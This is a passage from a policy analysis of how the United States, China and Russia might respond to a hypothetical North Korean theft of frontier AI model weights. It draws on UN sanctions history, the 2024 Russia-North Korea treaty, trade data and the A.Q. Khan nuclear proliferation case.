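The Americans did not quite agree among themselves either. Financial News' *Trump and Xi Reaffirm Goal of North Korea's Denuclearization* (2026) reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had spoken of denuclearizing "the Korean Peninsula". China long preferred that phrase because it would also rule out South Korean nuclear weapons and American ones based in the South. In recent years Xi has stopped using even that phrase, raising concerns that China now tolerates North Korea's weapons.

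Guo's answer may have been an attempt to avoid offending North Korea rather than a denial of what Xi had said in private. *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Chinese statements in May did not affirm the American claim about Iran's nuclear weapons either. But by September China had published an understanding on Iran and still had not published one on North Korea. If the White House announced that China had agreed to act against North Korean model thieves, it would be wise to wait for the Chinese text.

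### Why the consensus ended

Worse relations with the United States partly explain the veto, at least for China. In 2017 Trump offered Xi better trade terms in return for help with North Korea. By 2022 the two countries had been through a trade war, and Zhang complained about American military policy when he explained China's veto. But bad relations did not stop Russia from cooperating in 2017. It voted for the August resolution three days after Trump signed a law tightening sanctions on Russia, which had just ordered the United States to cut hundreds of staff from its missions there.

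To the extent that relations were the cause, an AI agreement reached this year might not survive the next dispute over Taiwan or chips. The United States tightened its chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen summit, and Xi still called for closer coordination on AI, which is a mildly encouraging sign.

The war in Ukraine explains Russia's veto in 2024 much better than the two vetoes in 2022. China and Russia had been trying to ease the sanctions since 2019, more than two years before the full-scale invasion. China vetoed the 2022 resolution even though it received no North Korean weapons for a war of its own. The war probably made Russia less willing to compromise in May 2022, and it later gave Russia a direct interest in stopping the Panel's investigations.

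Russia's behaviour in 2024 suggests that a government will protect North Korea when an investigation might expose its own dealings. If North Korea had given Russia or China a copy of a stolen model, that government would have a similar reason to obstruct any search. The United States and China could avoid a Russian veto by agreeing between themselves, but that would not help if China had the copy.

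China and Russia say the sanctions had failed. This is partly convincing, since North Korea kept its weapons and built more. But China had relaxed its own enforcement, so it is unclear what strict sanctions would have achieved. The deeper disagreement was over the purpose of the sanctions. China saw them as a way to start negotiations and thought North Korea's pause in testing deserved some relief, while the United States wanted much more disarmament first. In 2017 both could vote for the same text while expecting different things from it, but the failure of the talks in 2019 made the difference hard to ignore. This disagreement seems to best explain how the consensus began to break down, although rivalry with the United States and the war in Ukraine then made it much harder to repair.

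In an AI agreement, the two governments should therefore settle in advance what would end any measures they took after a theft. That may be easier for model weights than for nuclear weapons, because a stolen model goes out of date. Extra checks on who rents large servers, for example, could expire after two years, by which time free models might well have overtaken the stolen one. An expiry date would have put the sanctions on North Korea's nuclear programme at risk every year. It would do much less harm here, and it might make China more willing to agree.

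## Does Russia's partnership weaken Chinese pressure? The 2024 treaty and technology transfer

Russia's support has probably made North Korea better able to resist Chinese pressure and China less willing to apply it. But China still accounts for nearly all of North Korea's recorded trade, and Russia could not quickly replace China. If North Korea stole a model, Russia might cause more trouble by taking a copy than by weakening Chinese pressure.

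### What the treaty requires

Putin and Kim Jong Un signed a Treaty on Comprehensive Strategic Partnership in Pyongyang on 19 June 2024. It took effect on 4 December, according to Interfax's *Russia-N. Korea Treaty of Comprehensive Strategic Partnership takes effect* (2024). Article 4 requires each country to provide military and other assistance immediately, by all means at its disposal, if an armed attack puts the other in a state of war, according to the translation in TRANSCEND Media Service's *Full Text of Russia-North Korea Strategic Agreement* (2024). China made North Korea nearly the same promise in 1961. The Russian treaty also requires the assistance to comply with both countries' laws and with the UN Charter's article on self-defence.

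Article 10 commits the two countries to encourage joint research in several fields, including space, biology, peaceful nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. It sets no projects or budgets and does not mention chips. Article 18 requires them to share information for investigating computer crime. It does not explicitly bar them from hacking each other, although North Korean hackers had been inside a Russian missile manufacturer's network two years earlier.

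Article 16 would matter most after a theft. It rejects "unilateral coercive measures", Russia's usual term for American and European sanctions, though NK News notes that the word "sanctions" appears nowhere in the treaty. Each country promises not to join such measures against the other and to reduce their effects. Each must also try to limit the spread of information that a third country could use to impose them. If Russian police found evidence that North Korea had stolen a model, the treaty would therefore give them a reason to withhold that evidence from the United States.

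UN sanctions are not unilateral, so Article 16 does not excuse Russia from enforcing them. But Article 5 is broader. It forbids each country from making agreements with other countries that are directed against its partner's security or "other key interests". Russia could cite Article 5 to decline if the United States and China invited it to join an agreement on stolen weights.

Russia and North Korea have not always waited for legal authority to cooperate. North Korean troops began arriving in Russia by early October 2024, two months before the treaty took effect, and North Korea later cited the treaty to justify sending them. The two governments could presumably share a stolen model without legal authority too.

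### What has moved each way

MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) gives a detailed account of the exchanges up to April 2025. Chatham House's *North Korea’s military partnership with Russia has consequences far beyond Ukraine* (2026) has more recent totals. Much of the evidence comes from South Korea, Ukraine and unnamed MSMT countries, which all have reasons to publicise the partnership, so the table also shows how well other evidence supports each reported transfer.

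| Transfer | Evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Troops to Russia** | Both governments acknowledged them in April 2025; South Korea estimates more than 16,000 personnel | Confirmed, but the number is an estimate |
| **Artillery shells to Russia** | Outside researchers estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million by March 2025; South Korea now says more than 15 million | Confirmed, but the total is very uncertain |
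| **Ballistic missiles to Russia** | Investigators examined debris in Ukraine; one MSMT country counted at least 100 in 2024 | Confirmed, but the number comes from one government |
| **Refined oil to North Korea** | Satellite images showed tankers making 43 visits to a Russian terminal in 2024, enough for over a million barrels | Well supported |
| **Air defence vehicle to North Korea** | One MSMT country reported at least one Pantsir, which shoots down aircraft and drones | Probable |
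| **Missile performance data to North Korea** | One MSMT country reported it; Ukraine says the missiles became far more accurate | Probable |
| **Jamming equipment to North Korea** | MSMT says only that Russia "is believed" to have sent it | Suspected |
| **Jet drone technology to North Korea** | Ukraine's president said so in October 2026 | Suspected |
| **Submarine reactor technology to North Korea** | Unconfirmed reports | Suspected |

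The evidence on missiles is unusually good. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, found Korean characters on parts of one missile and a mark on another that may indicate it was made in 2024, the year Russia fired it. Ukrainian sources first estimated that the missiles landed one to three kilometres from their targets, but by early 2025 they put the error at 50 to 100 metres. Russian data or components could explain the improvement, but North Korea may also have learned from seeing its missiles used.

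The drone claim reported by BlackSeaNews (2026) relies on a statement by President Volodymyr Zelensky. He also said in August that up to 50,000 more North Korean troops might go to Russia, but in *All the Way With Moscow?*, Lim and Lee (2026) found no corroboration of a mass movement of troops that month.

Nobody outside the two governments knows what Russia has paid. LeidenAsiaCentre's *Beyond Isolation* gives an estimate of about $20 billion in wartime benefits, from weapons, technology, labourers and troops. Chatham House cites a study that valued six months of munitions at $4.3 billion to $4.8 billion, but warns that North Korea did not necessarily receive that much cash, since Russia has paid partly in oil and food. An article in The Korea Times (2025) suggested that Russia had shortchanged North Korea. Guseinova, a researcher it quotes, thought Kim mainly wanted political gains, such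 as an end to his isolation.

MSMT reports that Russia also let KKBC, the North Korean bank that Dandong Hongxiang served, make payments through rouble accounts in South Ossetia, a Russian-controlled region of Georgia. China could therefore close every KKBC account in Dandong without cutting the bank off from foreign payments, though KKBC would need suppliers willing to accept roubles.

Military cooperation seems likely to continue. According to the Lowy Institute's *North Korea's battlefield dividend*, Russia's defence minister has announced a cooperation plan for 2027 to 2031, and North Korea has received samples of captured Western technology. But it is unclear how much of its own advanced technology Russia will share. Lim and Lee expect North Korea to demand more of that technology, and sooner, if Russia asks for a large new deployment of troops. A stolen frontier model would give Kim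 something else to offer in return, without risking his soldiers.

### AI, hacking and chips

The evidence of cooperation on AI and hacking is much thinner. The treaty has a clause on AI research, and the October 2026 agreement covers educational exchanges in the field. Russia also hosts North Korean IT workers and carries some of North Korea's internet traffic through TransTeleCom. That makes Russia a useful base for hackers, but it does not show that the two countries' intelligence agencies plan attacks together or share what they steal.

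Flying drones in the war may be helping North Korea develop AI. Hosaka and Kim (2026), in *Asia’s Fallout from Russia’s War Against Ukraine*, cite a Ukrainian military report that North Korean troops in Russia flew drones to find targets for rocket attacks. Recordings from such flights could help train software to recognise vehicles, although nobody appears to have shown that North Korea uses them this way.

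Russia would be a poor source of chips because the United States and its allies have restricted chip exports to it since 2022, and it has to smuggle in many of the chips it uses. It could still spare the two servers that a stolen model might need, and North Korea could run the model in Russia, where neither American nor Chinese police could seize it.

### A client with two patrons

A patron can change its client's behaviour by threatening to withhold something the client values more than what it is asked to give up. A second patron weakens that threat by replacing part of the loss. After China and the Soviet Union fell out during the Cold War, Kim Il Sung, Kim Jong Un's grandfather, took help from both without obeying either. He lost that advantage when the Soviet Union collapsed and Russia turned to South Korea. In 2017 Russia voted for the same sanctions as China, so North Korea had no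 second patron willing to make up for its lost exports.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much Russia's support might now weaken Chinese pressure. China's exports to North Korea average about $200 million a month. Suppose China withheld half of them to make Kim give up a stolen model, and Russia replaced $30 million of the missing $100 million. North Korea would lose $70 million a month. If Kim thought the model had a 10% chance of earning another $3.5 billion, roughly what was left of the Binance money after the freezes, its expected value to him would be $350 million. He could hold out for five months before losing more than he expected to gain, compared with three and a half months without Russia.

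On these assumptions, Russia's help matters, but less than the amount Kim hopes to steal. The calculation also understates Chinese pressure, because a factory that can't get a Chinese spare part may lose far more than the part's price, and stolen cryptocurrency can't buy the part if nobody else sells it.

Russia probably has a larger effect on China's willingness to press North Korea. Hosaka and Kim argue that China has chosen to embrace North Korea rather than pressure it, partly to keep it from drifting further towards Russia. They cite a Japanese government count in which high-level visits between Russia and North Korea rose from eight in 2023 to 46 in 2024, while those between China and North Korea rose only from four to six.

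Russia's help could give China more room to put pressure on North Korea, though nothing China has done since 2024 suggests that its leaders see it that way. China has avoided severe pressure because it fears a North Korean collapse. Russian fuel and food make a collapse less likely, so China could withhold more than before without endangering Kim's government.

Analysts disagree about how long North Korea will have two patrons. Chatham House expects its partnership with Russia to outlive the war in Ukraine. It cites military, economic and strategic interests, and the first road bridge between the countries, which opened in September 2026. Abramson (2026), in *The Russia-North Korea Partnership*, considers the relationship purely transactional. If Abramson is right, Russia would have less reason to support Kim once it needed fewer shells, and Chinese pressure would matter more. But Russia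 would still be interested in buying a stolen model.

### What North Korea still needs from China

Chinese customs recorded $2.53 billion of trade with North Korea in the first ten months of 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* (2026). Nearly $2 billion of that was Chinese exports. If trade continues at the same rate, the year's total will exceed the $2.79 billion of 2019, the last year before the pandemic. In October, the latest month reported, China exported $206.5 million of goods to North Korea, led by fabrics and soybean oil, according to Sokolin's *Fabrics and human wigs drive North Korea-China trade in October* (2026).

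South Korea's trade promotion agency put China's share of North Korean trade at 98.2% in 2025 (The Korea Times, 2026). Such figures leave out arms, smuggled goods and the wages of workers abroad, so they greatly understate Russia's importance. If the $20 billion estimate is right, North Korea's gains from the war equal about seven years of recorded trade with China.

Money from Russia has taken away some of China's leverage as a source of income for North Korea, but China has kept most of its leverage as a supplier of goods. Joung Eun-lee, a researcher at a South Korean state institute, told Reuters that Russia supplies important goods such as refined petroleum and medicines, while China can provide nearly everything else. Satellite images from November showed dozens of heavy lorries at the Chinese end of the New Yalu Bridge, which opened in October, but only a handful of vehicles on the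 new road bridge to Russia.

Russia can best replace China as a supplier of fuel. The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026) cites a South Korean intelligence assessment that North Korea's refined oil imports from Russia and China exceeded seven times the UN limit in 2025, which would be more than 3.5 million barrels. But North Korea also needs Chinese crude, and Russia would need time to arrange enough ships or trains to replace it.

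### From unease to a state visit

China's relations with North Korea were cool in 2024. The 75th anniversary of their diplomatic ties passed without major celebrations, and South Korean media reported that Kim Jong Un had privately called China a "mortal enemy". Relations then improved quickly. Kim Jong Un attended a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, and that year's Chinese defence white paper dropped the phrase "denuclearisation of the Korean Peninsula", which Hosaka and Kim interpret as tacit acceptance of North Korea's weapons.

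Xi visited Pyongyang in June 2026, for the first time in seven years. Ji reports in the South China Morning Post that monthly trade between the two countries had just reached its highest level in nearly a decade. Kim arrived in Beijing on 1 December. AsiaOne's *Hosting Kim for first state visit, Xi urges deeper China-North Korea ties* (2026) describes the trip as the first state visit by a North Korean leader in more than four decades.

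In Xinhua's *Xi holds talks with Kim* (2026), Xi recalls that China and North Korea commemorated the 65th anniversary of their defence treaty together, and promises that China's support for Kim "will remain unchanged". The Korea Times' *Kim, Xi agree on jointly defending sovereignty, security in Beijing talks* (2026) notes that neither country's state media mentioned the nuclear programme. The public reports give no sign that Xi raised North Korea's hacking.

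The recent warming between China and North Korea would make it awkward for China to punish a theft soon afterwards. It also gives China more to withhold, including summits, infrastructure and easier border crossings. Experts cited in The Straits Times' *North Korean leader Kim Jong Un arrives in Beijing* (2026) think Kim wants more economic help and Xi may want leverage with Trump. If they are right, Xi might help the United States deal with a stolen model in exchange for something China wanted, such as looser chip restrictions, but would be less interested in helping for nothing.

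The partnership with Russia would matter least for quick searches and seizures inside China, which don't depend on pressuring Kim, unless China avoided even those to keep him friendly. Chinese police don't need his agreement to search an address in China, and Russia cannot stop them.

### Would Russia want the weights more than China?

Russia may not gain much more than China from stolen weights, even though its own models are much weaker, because it can download nearly all the leading Chinese models for free. Its gain would be the difference between the stolen model and the best free one. China also has more chips and stronger developers, so it could make better use of the weights to train its own models. Russia would gain more from a theft if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models.

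Russia seems more likely than China to accept stolen weights, even if it does not value them more. It has less to lose, because it is already under heavy American sanctions and, unlike China, has no AI dialogue with the United States to protect. It is also at war, and if the model can find software flaws, Russian intelligence agencies could immediately use it against Ukraine and its supporters.

China might dislike North Korea sharing the model with Russia. Russian hackers could use it against Chinese companies too, and North Korea's other patron would have something valuable that China lacked.

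### What the United States and China could do without Russia

An agreement between the United States and China would still cover most of the places where North Korea's helpers are known to work. Most of North Korea's overseas IT workers are in China, as are the brokers, the data centres and the main trade route. If Chinese police seized the only copies of the stolen model within hours, Russia's absence from the agreement would make no difference.

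Russia's partnership with North Korea would matter more with each day that passed. The thieves could send the stolen model to a Russian server as easily as to a Chinese one, and Russia could take in North Korean workers whom China expelled. Russia could also veto any Security Council resolution ordering it to cooperate. The United States and China would do better to agree on fast searches in China than on long-term penalties that Russia could help North Korea avoid.

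China could also ask Russia not to accept the weights, and Russia would have reason to listen. Hosaka and Kim argue that Russia's war effort increasingly depends on China and North Korea. But they also cite a report that Foreign Minister Wang Yi told the EU's foreign policy chief that China did not want Russia to lose in Ukraine. China would be unlikely to endanger that war effort over a stolen American model.

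## Earlier patrons: Pakistan, A.Q. Khan and North Korea's bomb

North Korea's ability to enrich uranium comes partly from technology that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, stole in the Netherlands in the 1970s. Pakistan's two patrons, the United States and China, knew it was trying to build a nuclear bomb and tolerated this because they wanted its help with something else. But the United States stopped two of its other partners, South Korea and Taiwan, from building one. These cases suggest that a patron restrains a client when the client depends on it heavily and the patron doesn't need the client's help with something more urgent.

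### The theft in the Netherlands

A uranium bomb needs uranium with a much higher share of the light isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium has. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules move outwards, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Thousands of centrifuges connected in sequence repeat this step until the uranium is rich enough. In the early 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were developing this technology through a joint company, Urenco. *Maintain Impediments* (Burr, 2019) reports that the United States had been working with all three countries since 1960 to keep the technology secret.

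Khan joined a Dutch subcontractor in May 1972. Laufer (2005) writes in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* that Khan visited the enrichment plant at Almelo within a week, without official clearance but with his employers' consent. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and that September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. Later that year he spent 16 days translating German centrifuge designs without supervision. He left for Pakistan in December 1975 with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers.

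According to a British government file summarised in *Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021), Khan's employer mistakenly gave him secret documents that his clearance did not cover, and let him take papers home to translate with his wife's help. The file contains no sign that he took the job in order to steal. India's nuclear test may have changed his mind. An engineer at an AI laboratory could likewise decide to steal after passing a background check.

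American intelligence may have let Khan get away. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975, later said the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to hold him so the agency could follow him and learn more, Dawn reports. But the British file suggests officials did not understand how serious the theft was until 1979. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeals court overturned the conviction because he had not received a proper summons. An intelligence agency that discovered a theft of model weights might also be tempted to watch the thieves. Waiting would be riskier than it was with Khan, because the thieves could meanwhile copy the file many times.

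### China's help to Pakistan

China and Pakistan were both rivals of India, and China had been Pakistan's main arms supplier since the 1960s. The most detailed account of China's nuclear help comes from papers Khan gave to a British journalist, which Smith and Warrick reported on in 2009 in *Pakistan’s Khan confirms China’s help with nukes*. Khan wrote that a Pakistani military aircraft left the Chinese city of Urumqi in 1982 with enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs, and that China also supplied the blueprint of a bomb it had tested. He said Mao Zedong and Bhutto had approved the arrangement years earlier, and that Pakistan sent China enrichment technology in return.

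Khan was under house arrest when the story appeared and had reason to share the blame with governments. But American officials corroborated the uranium transfer, telling Smith and Warrick that they had known about it for decades. They had once raised it privately with China, which denied it, and never imposed direct sanctions over it. Mao's approval is harder to confirm. If Khan was right about the return shipment, China helped a partner use stolen European technology and then took a share of it. That would be the closest precedent for China accepting a copy of stolen weights.

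For years, Chinese diplomats evaded questions about whether China was helping Pakistan build a bomb. In 1982 they would not give a clear answer, according to declassified American documents published by the National Security Archive (2004), a research group in Washington. In January 1984 Premier Zhao Ziyang said at the White House that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. Seven years later, Chinese officials described Pakistan's programme as basically defensive and a check on India.

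China's policy eventually changed. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. In 1996, after American complaints that a Chinese firm had sold Pakistan magnets for centrifuges, it promised not to assist nuclear facilities closed to international inspectors. China wanted American reactors, and Congress had made their sale conditional on a president certifying China's conduct. No president gave that certification until 1997, 12 years after the two countries signed their nuclear cooperation agreement. The United States could perhaps offer China advanced chips as a similar reward for acting against model thieves, but it would need results much sooner.

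### American tolerance during the Afghan war

In April 1979 the United States cut off aid to Pakistan after learning about its enrichment plant at Kahuta. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan to pass weapons to the Afghan resistance. On 8 January 1980 the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Deng called this "a very good approach", according to Dawn's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option*. China and the United States thus cooperated over Pakistan's bomb by agreeing to tolerate it.

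Pakistan's ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, broke his promises. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* describes how President Ronald Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former CIA deputy director, to confront Zia in 1982. Zia first accepted that the American evidence must be true, then denied everything. Walters decided that Zia either did not know the facts or was a "superb and patriotic liar".

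In September 1984 Reagan asked Zia to keep enrichment below 5%, enough for a power station but not for a bomb. One of his advisers wanted to threaten explicitly to end American aid. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) shows that Reagan's letter contained no such threat, and Zia's reply did not mention the limit.

American authorities could be lenient with smugglers too. In 1984 customs agents in Houston arrested Nazir Ahmed Vaid, a Pakistani who was trying to buy switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. He made a deal with prosecutors, and his main punishment was deportation. State Department lawyers had asked for a vigorous prosecution, but an official at the US arms control agency admitted that the department might have been reluctant to push too hard for fear of upsetting Pakistan. China's handling of Dandong Hongxiang, the company that traded with North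 Korea, is therefore not unusual for a patron.

Even so, the United States secretly tried to persuade other countries not to sell Pakistan equipment, according to the Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981*. After a theft, China could similarly refuse to criticise North Korea while quietly making it harder for the country to rent servers.

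The United States used its strongest form of pressure, suspending aid, only in 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan and Washington needed Pakistan less. By then, American intelligence agencies believed that Pakistan had assembled the cores of several bombs, and it was too late to stop the programme.

### Iran, North Korea and Libya

Khan began exporting partly because he had surplus centrifuge parts. Laufer describes how Pakistan moved to a faster centrifuge in the 1980s, leaving Khan with parts for the older type. He had also reportedly begun ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed, and Western intelligence agencies apparently did not notice that he had started to sell them. North Korea might similarly keep a stolen model secret while it was useful, then sell it after stealing a better one.

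Iran is believed to have been Khan's first customer. He reportedly sent it more than 2,000 centrifuge components and assemblies by 1995. He also seems to have offered Iraq a bomb design in 1990, but the Iraqis suspected a trap.

Khan's dealings with North Korea grew out of Pakistan's missile cooperation with the country, which began in 1992. His laboratory adapted a North Korean design for its Ghauri missile, and he visited North Korea at least 13 times. Investigators suspect that Pakistan traded enrichment technology for the missile technology, beginning around 1997, but the dates and terms are uncertain. According to DW's *Nuclear conspiracy*, Khan admitted giving North Korea centrifuges and drawings.

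Nobody has established how much Pakistan's government knew. Khan said the army chief, Jehangir Karamat, knew about the exchange, but Karamat denied it. Khan also released a letter, dated 1998 and apparently from a North Korean official, that said one Pakistani military official had received $3 million. The Pakistani officials named in the letter called it a fake, and the journalist who obtained it said he could not verify it.

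Khan helped North Korea develop enrichment, a second way of making bomb material. North Korea could already make plutonium, so he did not give it its first bomb. North Korean Economy Watch's *A.Q. Kahn claims Pakistan military sold nuclear technology to the DPRK* (2011) reports that North Korea showed American experts an enrichment plant in late 2010 and said it was working. There seems to be no public evidence that China, a patron of both countries, tried to stop the exchange.

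Libya was Khan's most ambitious customer. In 1997 it received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for 200 more, and in 2000 it ordered components for 10,000 of a faster type. Khan reportedly earned more than $100 million from Libya alone.

### The exposure of 2003 and 2004

In October 2003 authorities intercepted a German ship, the BBC China, on its way to Libya with parts for 1,000 centrifuges. A Malaysian company had made the parts, and Khan's associates had sent them through Dubai. Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme that December.

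The Libyans also handed over bomb designs, in two plastic shopping bags from a clothing shop in Islamabad. *Libyan Arms Designs Traced Back to China* (Warrick and Slevin, 2004) reports that the papers included step-by-step instructions for a bomb weighing about 1,000 pounds, similar to one China had tested in the 1960s. A few key parts were missing. Some pages were in Chinese, and many were copies of copies. David Albright and Corey Hinderstein, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Design That Ended Up in Libya*, say the papers also contained notes from lectures by Chinese weapons experts.

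The designs are stronger evidence of Chinese help than Khan's later account, because investigators could examine them. They do not show that China knew Khan had sold them to Libya. China had apparently chosen to help Pakistan and then lost control of who else received its design. Jonathan Wolfsthal of the Carnegie Endowment told Warrick and Slevin that China had made a huge mistake, and that the United States had also made one by looking the other way in the 1980s.

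On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said he had acted on his own initiative. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him soon afterwards. The United States again needed Pakistan for a war in Afghanistan, and in June it named Pakistan a major non-NATO ally. Pakistan did not let foreign investigators question Khan directly. Instead, its intelligence service wrote a report on him, apparently for foreign governments. Arms Control Wonk's *AQ Khan Documents* (2011) found the report revealing mainly for what it left out.

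North Korea could respond to an exposed theft of weights in a similar way, by producing a hacker who confessed to acting alone. The hacker would then be a non-state actor as defined in Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted less than three months after Khan's confession. China might welcome the hacker's confession because it could then condemn the theft without condemning North Korea.

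### South Korea and Taiwan

The United States was much firmer with South Korea. President Park Chung Hee began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops. His government arranged to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the whole relationship, including military protection and help with nuclear power stations. South Korea gave up the plant in early 1976.

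Taiwan took longer to give up its programme. It began working towards a bomb after China's first nuclear test in 1964. In 1976 it promised the United States that it would not extract plutonium, but some work continued in secret. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior scientist at its nuclear research institute who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. American officials then made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor and end the programme. The United States might also need an informer to discover that North Korea had a stolen model.

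Taiwan and South Korea both relied on the United States for their defence. The United States had no reason to want either of them to have a bomb, which might have provoked China or North Korea. Lanoszka (2018) argues in *Atomic Assurance* that American coercion mattered less in such cases than many analysts assume, and that a partner's economic or technological dependence did more to halt its programme. If he is right, China's dominance of North Korean trade is a better reason to expect Chinese pressure to work than its defence treaty is. But Taiwan and South Korea, unlike North Korea, had no finished weapons and no other patron like Russia to turn to.

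### When rival powers cooperate

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, explain why rivals might help each other keep weaker states from getting nuclear weapons. At first, each superpower saw advantages in letting some of its clients have them. Then France became a difficult ally for the United States and China broke with the Soviet Union, and both superpowers concluded that a nuclear-armed ally was harder to control. Neither wanted to hold its clients back while the other armed its own, so they reached a private understanding that both would restrain their clients. Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers sometimes hid it and because it left other states worse off.

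The superpowers had the means to coerce only a few states, so the arrangement also depended on most governments giving up nuclear weapons willingly. Governments were more likely to do this if they expected the superpowers to stop their neighbours from getting the weapons. Coe and Vaynman found support for the theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty or broke it.

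The historian Leopoldo Nuti disputes part of this in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*. He thinks the Soviet Union cared mainly about keeping nuclear weapons from West Germany, and that both superpowers relaxed their opposition to proliferation when they had more urgent concerns. He points out that the Soviet Union did not criticise India's 1974 test, partly because a nuclear India might help balance China. Pakistan's case fits his view better than it fits a general rule of collusion.

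| Client | Patron | What the patron wanted from the client | What the patron did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pakistan** | United States | Help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan | Tolerated the programme until 1990, while blocking some supplies |
| **Pakistan** | China | A counterweight to India | Helped with the bomb |
| **India** | Soviet Union | A counterweight to China | Did not criticise the 1974 test |
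| **South Korea** | United States | A stable ally that did not provoke its neighbours | Pressed it to cancel the French plant |
| **Taiwan** | United States | No crisis with China | Made it close the reactor |

China's wish to keep North Korea as a buffer, and to stop it drifting towards Russia, would be similar reasons to tolerate a theft.

### Would the theory apply to AI?

Coe and Vaynman's argument holds only if both great powers fear what their own clients would do with the technology, each trusts the other to restrain its clients, and most other states are willing to go without it. Their model also assumes that two superpowers dominate. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer, asks whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did.

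The break-in at DJI gave China some reason to fear its client North Korea, but much less than the Soviet Union had to fear China, a huge neighbour that had become its enemy.

Mutual restraint would be harder to arrange for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. In the 1960s the United States could offer the Soviet Union a West Germany without nuclear weapons, which the Soviets badly wanted. The United States has no comparable offer for China on AI, because American allies can already pay to use leading American models and download Chinese ones. China would probably ask for chips instead.

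Probably few governments would both want to steal a frontier model and be able to, so enforcement might take few resources. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty also promised countries without nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology. Governments that cannot get access to a model such as Mythos have less reason to help protect it.

The assumption of two dominant powers fits AI fairly well, since the United States and China build nearly all the leading models, though Russia could still shelter a stolen copy. Cooperation on nuclear weapons is also weakening. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* attributes this to growing competition between the great powers, and Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, find that American efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons are becoming less effective.

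The theory therefore only modestly supports the idea that China would act. It explains how China could come to see a North Korean model as its own problem, but China would first have to conclude that the danger of North Korea having the model outweighed the country's value as a buffer.

### Where the comparison fails

Bomb designs are the part of the Khan story most like model weights. Anyone with a photocopier could reproduce them, and in 2004 investigators could not tell who else had a set. But Libya could not build a bomb with the designs alone. It also needed enriched uranium, and its order for 10,000 centrifuges involved about a million parts, which companies had to manufacture and ship, and the authorities could stop a ship. North Korea could run a stolen model on perhaps two servers and receive the weights without any shipment.

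Pakistan first enriched uranium more than two years after Khan left the Netherlands, and it did not have enough for a weapon until the mid-1980s. Its patrons had about a decade to change their minds. North Korean engineers might get a stolen model running within days or weeks, so if the Chinese government spent months deciding what to do, it could lose its chance to prevent the model's use.

A stolen model may also be harder to notice than an enrichment plant, which needs buildings, equipment and foreign suppliers. The United States learned of Pakistan's plant at Kahuta while it was still new. But nuclear proliferation can be hard to notice too, and Western intelligence agencies apparently missed Khan's early exports.

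The Chinese bomb design was more than 30 years old when Libya received it, and it would still have been useful to a country with enough enriched uranium. A stolen AI model, by contrast, would probably do most of its damage in the months before free models caught up with it. The United States spent 12 years using reactor sales to change China's nuclear exports, but it would need to offer China a reason to act in the first days after a theft.
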